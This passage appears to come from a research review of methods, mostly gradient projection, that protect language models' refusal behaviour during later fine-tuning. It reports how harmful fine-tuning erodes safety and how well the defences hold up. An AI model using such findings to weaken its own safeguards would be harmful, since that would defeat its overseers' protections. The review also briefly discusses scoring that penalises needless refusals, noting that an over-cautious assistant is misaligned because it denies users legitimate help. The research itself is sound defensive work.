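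In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) do the reverse of OGPSA, protecting safety while a model learns other things. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples for each.

To find the directions to protect, SafeAnchor takes 500 examples of refusals and ordinary helpful replies. For each adapter, it computes the gradient u of the log-probability of each reply and averages the products:

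F = average of uuᵀ

This is an estimate of the Fisher information. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions along which a small change most affects the probabilities of these replies. About eight of them account for 90% of the total, out of 131,072 dimensions. If Π is the projection onto them, the update is

ĝ = g − (1 − α)Πg

With α = 0 this is strict projection, as in OGD. The adaptive version uses a larger α in adapters that matter less for safety, so they can learn more.

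The full method has two further parts. An extra loss penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on the 500 examples, and this part of the gradient bypasses the projection. After each domain, SafeAnchor also tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if refusals have dropped by more than 5%, it trains for 200 steps on a mixture of safety and domain data. Both additions train on stored examples or their inputs, as replay does. Fortunately, Guo, Wu and Yiu also report results without them. These are for Llama:

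| Method | Safety | Performance on the three domains |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| LoRA without protection | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| EWC | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Replay, with 10% safety examples | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Strict projection only | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Adaptive projection only | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeGrad removes the part of each update that conflicts with a safety gradient, much as A-GEM would. Protecting several directions in each adapter worked better here. Strict projection prevented about three quarters of the loss in safety and still allowed about four fifths of the learning. It preserved far more safety than replay, although replay learned the new domains better. In most experiments on images, replay preserves more than projection does.

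The safety score averages refusals, truthfulness and lack of social bias, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in another, as with A-GEM's constraint.

SafeAnchor still loses some safety with each new domain. In a longer run that added finance and science, its safety score after each domain was 89.8, 87.1, 85.2, 83.4 and 81.6, a loss of about two points per domain with no clear sign of levelling off. Without protection, the score fell to 24.9. SafeAnchor recomputes its directions after each domain and merges them with the old ones. Leaving out this step lowered the score after three domains from 85.2 to 80.1.

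The training used AdamW, a version of Adam, and the paper describes no correction for the optimizer's rescaling of steps, so some of this loss may be avoidable.

### Finding directions with a small anchor set

*Beyond Retention* (Meng, 2026) proposes Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up (OSW), which protects earlier tasks from later ones. Before each new task, a temporary copy of the model trains for a few steps on an anchor set of a few examples from every earlier task. The gradients from these steps indicate which directions in parameter space matter for those tasks. OSW finds the strongest of these directions by singular value decomposition and removes them from every update on the new task. It works only on LoRA parameters, which keeps the calculation small.

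Meng trained a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters on four tasks in sequence. The main aim was to preserve the model's Python code completion during later training on science questions. Meng uses the term "structural safety", but none of the tasks involves refusals or norms.

| Final score | Stance of tweets | Meeting summaries | Python code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 63.0 | 29.7 | 10.50 | 73.0 |
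| Replay | 76.0 | 33.8 | 8.37 | 67.0 |
| OSW | 61.0 | 27.0 | 10.57 | 73.0 |

Replay did worse than OSW on code, and Meng concludes that OSW protects performance on code from interference. But the model with no protection did as well as OSW. The difference of 0.07 points is far too small to count as evidence on a test set of 400 examples. OSW also did worse than plain training on the two oldest tasks.

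One possible reason is that OSW computes its directions once and then trains for 700 steps, so the directions may be badly out of date by the end. This is hard to investigate further because the paper's appendix gives some settings only as placeholders, such as "[e.g., 50 steps]".

### Whether safety has directions of its own

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that safety can't be separated from general learning in this way. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the weights before alignment from the weights after it. They tried the strongest directions in the difference, which are natural candidates for carrying safety, and also directions from training on safe replies alone.

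They then fine-tuned the models on maths problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of the weight change along the candidate directions. Keeping this part made the maths training more useful and the harmful training more harmful than keeping an equal share along random directions. Changes along the candidate directions seem to have a large effect, whatever their purpose.

Removing harm selectively didn't work either. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, fine-tuning raised the maths accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.61 to 0.73 and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99, on a scale from 1 to 5. With a projection that removed half of the directions, accuracy rose only to 0.65 and harmfulness to 1.69. The projection therefore removed about two thirds of the accuracy gain and just under three fifths of the increase in harmfulness.

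This is a serious problem for methods that filter a model after training. It matters less for OGD and related methods, because Ponkshe and colleagues projected only the finished weight change, while OGD projects every update. If a direction is blocked during training, the model may learn the same thing by moving in another, which it can't do when the projection comes only at the end.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, raise a different objection, that the "safety region" a method finds depends on the examples used to find it. They ran several published methods on ten sets of harmful requests and measured overlap by dividing the number of weights or neurons that all ten runs selected by the number that at least one run selected. For methods that select individual weights or neurons, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. It fell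 to between 0.14 and 0.37 after they removed the parts that also served ordinary requests. For a method that selects adapter weights, the overlap was 0.01 on Mistral. They couldn't reproduce the published results of a method that selects whole layers.

Agreement among all ten runs is a demanding test. If there were a fixed core of safety weights and each run found a random 95% of it, all ten runs would agree on only 60% of the core (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). On the same assumption, a score of 0.15 would mean that each run finds 83%. Low scores therefore don't rule out a core, but they do suggest that relying on one set of examples would leave part of it unprotected.

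In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that ten directions per block of parameters accounted for 85% of the squared length of safety gradients in Llama-3.1-8B. The figure was 45% for maths gradients and 35% for code gradients. Safety seems to need relatively few directions, which would leave most of the space free for other learning. The angle between safety and task gradients was often obtuse, even for harmless tasks.

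At every step, the method checks the angle between the new task's gradient and the gradient from a single example in which the model declines to explain how to bypass safety checks. If the angle is acute, the method leaves the update unchanged, as A-GEM does. If it is obtuse, the method removes the main safety directions from the update. After training on code with this method, Llama complied with none of the harmful test requests, compared with 28.5% after plain fine-tuning. Its code score was 98.0%, compared with 98.3% after plain fine-tuning. When the training data was itself harmful, Llama complied with 1.9% of the requests instead of 95.5%.

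In these tests, Mistral's compliance with harmful requests fell from 23.6% before fine-tuning on maths to 1.8% afterwards. One likely reason is that the method keeps any step that also lowers the loss on its refusal example, so it can strengthen the model's refusals as well as preserve them.

Two further papers put the important directions in different places:

- *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) restricts adapter updates so that the model's internal responses to harmful requests stay unchanged, an approach similar to gradient projection memory. On Llama-2-7B, it kept safety at the level of the original model.
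- *AsFT* (2025) compared the weight change from alignment with the change from harmful fine-tuning, also in Llama-2-7B, and found them almost exactly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Subtracting the alignment direction from a harmful update would therefore remove almost nothing.

These results can be reconciled. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions that serve safety alone. SafeAnchor needs only enough directions outside the ones it protects for the model to learn medicine or law, and the table above suggests that it had them. How the directions are chosen also matters. Gradients on safety examples show what would change the model's refusals now, while the total weight change from alignment includes everything else that alignment taught.

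Safety gradients may need so few directions because refusals are much alike, which is worrying for norms that require more varied replies. Earlier research that *SafeAnchor* cites found that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, and teaching a model to begin with an apology may be a narrow change. When a model has to keep an employee's confidences, the right reply depends on who is asking, what the employee said and whether anyone is in danger. The gradients for this norm would probably spread over many more directions and share more of them with the gradients for answering managers.

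### From refusals to norms

None of these studies trains a language model on several norms in turn, and none includes GEM or A-GEM in its comparisons. *LifeAlign* (2025) comes closer, since it deals with repeated alignment over a model's lifetime, using a memory and training on preferences. Under one of its scoring guides, each answer is rated from 1 to 10 against a human reference, and refusing an ordinary, safe request gets the lowest mark. The average score can show that an assistant has become unhelpful or too cautious, but a few indiscreet replies would barely change it.

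The safety studies are a reasonable stand-in for one part of the office problem. They suggest that projection can protect a trained behaviour in a model of seven or eight billion parameters while it learns a new skill, and that a few hundred examples can be enough to find the directions to protect. SafeAnchor offers some encouragement to an operator who wants the assistant to learn contract law without forgetting discretion.

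These studies provide much less evidence about adding a norm that competes with discretion. Learning medicine or code rarely requires a reply that safety training forbids, but answering managers fully sometimes requires disclosing what someone said in confidence. The tests with harmful data do involve direct conflict, but the model should learn nothing from that data. With two legitimate norms, the assistant has to learn when one gives way to the other. The studies also treat safety as a single behaviour, so they can't show whether a rare norm survives among fifty others.

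A direct test would teach one model several norms in sequence, including some that conflict and some with few examples. It would compare GEM, A-GEM, OGD and replay using the same stored cases, and report each norm's lowest score during training as well as its final score. It would also need new situations, because a model that refuses to discuss any employee would do well on the confidentiality cases.

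Such tests are needed more if models go on learning after release. Developers check a model's conduct before they deploy it, but every later update can change that conduct, and with it the values the model in effect acts on. The change can be unintended, as the unprotected Llama's loss of safety shows. *SafeAnchor* also cites evidence that further training pulls models back towards their behaviour before alignment, more strongly in larger models, so results at seven billion parameters may be too optimistic for larger ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu could test their model between domains, but an assistant that learns from every conversation has no such natural break, so its operator would have to decide when to stop and check.
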